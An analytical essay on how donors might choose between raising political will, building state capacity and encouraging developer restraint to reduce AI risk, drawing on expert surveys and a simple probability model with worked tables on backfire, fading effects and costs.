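In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance and its effects on the long-term future, and 107 replied. It wanted to give the field a clearer idea of which intermediate goals to pursue, meaning goals more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but less specific than a particular project. Rethink Priorities sets terms for sharing the results, which limits their use in public debate. The results are also a poor guide to the present, because most respondents probably answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

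In a more recent survey, attendees of a February 2026 summit on existential risk could each pick up to three areas, from a list of 14, that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were the most popular. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

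This is good evidence that people in the field think it should work more with institutions. But it doesn't help us choose between awareness work and reform, because "policy and governance" could include either, and respondents could choose both that option and advocacy.

The sample was also narrow. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, and had then given them influential memos to read. The organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The invitations matter more than the memos, because people who already talk to one another can agree without any of them having independent evidence.

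The median respondent gave an even chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Someone who believes this should doubt that a broad reform needing twenty years to work would reduce risks from AI in time. A slow reform could still be in time for risks from bioengineering that may be decades away, such as mirror life.

CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, surveyed a wider group of 350 experts, most of whom thought AI governance was failing. One of their main fears was regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. More public concern could make capture harder, and so could paying regulators well enough that they don't depend on the companies for expertise. Either approach might therefore help with this problem, as with the one the summit's attendees described.

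### A model of will, capacity and restraint

In a simple model of this choice, either the government or the developers can prevent a disaster. The government succeeds if it has the political will to act and the capacity to act well. The developers succeed only if every one of them shows restraint, because a single careless company could cause the disaster.

Let W be the chance that the government has enough will, C the chance that it has enough capacity, and V the chance that all the developers restrain themselves. If will and capacity are independent, the government succeeds with a chance of W × C. The world is unprotected only if the government and the developers both fail, so

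protection = 1 − (1 − V)(1 − WC)

Suppose, as an invented example, that W is 0.2, C is 0.5, and each of five companies has an independent 0.6 chance of showing restraint. The chance that all five do is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. Protection is then 1 − 0.922 × 0.9, or about 17 per cent.

Now suppose that a donor can raise one of the inputs by 0.02. The table compares this first world, where will is scarce, with a second one where W is 0.8 and C is 0.2:

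| What rises by 0.02 | Added protection when will is scarce | Added protection when capacity is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Political will | 0.0092 | 0.0037 |
| State capacity | 0.0037 | 0.0148 |
| One company's restraint | 0.0023 | 0.0022 |

Awareness work is worth two and a half times as much as building capacity in the first world, but only a quarter as much in the second. This is because will (W) and capacity (C) multiply each other. A little more will helps only to the extent that the government can use it, so its value is proportional to C. Likewise, the value of a little more capacity is proportional to W. If a small increase in either costs the same, it is best to work on whichever is lower.

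For most of its history, DNA screening has looked like the first world, because a workable proposal existed and politicians felt free to postpone it. The gain-of-function rules of 2025 looked more like the second. These comparisons are rough because nobody can measure W or C directly.

Improving one company achieves little in either world because the other four could still cause the disaster. Raising all five companies' chances from 0.6 to 0.62 would add about 0.0125 in the first world, more than the same increase in political will would add. This favors industry-wide standards, even voluntary ones, over persuading the best company to improve slightly.

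The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the companies act independently. If all five always copied one another instead, V would be 0.6 and protection would be 64 per cent. Raising their shared restraint by 0.02 would then add 0.018, while the same rise in political will would add only 0.004. Real companies copy one another's policies but also compete, so V probably lies between 0.078 and 0.6, a range wide enough to change the answer.

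### Backfire, fading and delay

The table favours awareness work by leaving out the chance that a campaign does harm. Suppose that in the first world a campaign has an 80 per cent chance of raising W by 0.02 and a 20 per cent chance of lowering it by 0.03, perhaps by making the issue partisan. The average gain in W is then 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.03, or 0.01. This halves the campaign's value to 0.0046, which is still slightly more than capacity would add. Capacity would be the better choice if the chance of backfire were above about 24 per cent.

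Leicht fears that an AI safety movement would backfire, while Elmore thinks having no movement is the larger danger. In terms of the model, they disagree mostly about that percentage. Reform can backfire too, for example if a weak law convinces voters that the problem is solved.

The Effective Institutions Project also suggests asking how long an effect will last and whether a failed attempt would crowd out a better one over the next five years. A bill that fails badly may leave legislators unwilling to consider a much better bill on the same subject.

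Concern tends to fade, as searches for "AI extinction" did soon after the statement of May 2023. If half of a campaign's effect disappears each year, an eighth remains after three years. Capacity has the opposite problem, because an agency has to find money, recruit people and train them before it can do anything. Suppose that this takes two years and that the capacity then lasts. In the first world, and leaving out the risk of backfire, the two compare as follows:

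| Years after the money is spent | Added protection from awareness work | Added protection from capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0092 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0046 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0023 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0037 |

Awareness work is best done shortly before a decision, such as a vote or an election. If the decision is more than a couple of years away, it is better to build capacity first and campaign later. The effect of a campaign fades, but it lasts longer if the campaign gets a law passed in its first year. Supporters then don't have to sustain public concern for the rest of the decade, though they may have to defend the law.

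### Costs, and how each approach affects the other

Equal increases in will and capacity are unlikely to cost the same. Suppose that raising W by 0.02 takes a $10 million campaign, because it has to reach millions of voters, while raising C by 0.02 takes $2 million for a few dozen specialists. In the first world, each million dollars then adds about 0.0009 through awareness work and 0.0018 through capacity, so capacity becomes the better buy even though will is scarcer. With these values of W and C, this holds whenever raising capacity costs less than 40 per cent as much as raising will by the same amount.

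Awareness work could also turn out cheaper than institutional reform. ControlAI briefed British parliamentarians with a team of only three, while a government that wants skilled AI evaluators has to compete with the salaries that AI companies pay. But it would be a mistake to assume that all awareness work, from private briefings to national advertising, costs the same or is equally likely to backfire.

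Will, capacity and restraint are separate in the model so far, but each can raise the others. For example, worried legislators may pay for inspectors. If a campaign that raises W by 0.02 also raises C by 0.01 as a result, its value in the first world rises from 0.0092 to about 0.0113. Companies that expect regulation may also restrain themselves, which would raise V.

Capacity can raise political will by giving campaigners better evidence. Incident reports and independent audits can reveal a danger that the public would otherwise hear about only from people with a cause to promote. But this works only if the public can see them, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Competent officials may also reduce concern by reassuring people.

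The formula makes three simplifications that could matter more than any of these adjustments. It includes only one government, although a disaster could start in another country whose government does nothing. It treats protection as complete or absent, when most rules only lower a risk. It assumes that capacity is harmless while will is lacking, but a government that cares more about winning a race than about safety could use the same skilled staff to go faster.

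It may be most useful to find out first whether awareness or capacity is scarce. Suppose a donor thinks the two worlds in the first table are equally likely and, as in that table, the costs are equal. Always funding awareness work would add 0.0065 on average, and always funding capacity would add 0.0092. A donor who first found out which input was scarce, and then chose correctly, would add 0.0120, about 30 per cent more than by always funding capacity. Some of the research that campaigners would like to cut back could therefore pay for itself, if it shows whether a particular law lacks votes or staff.
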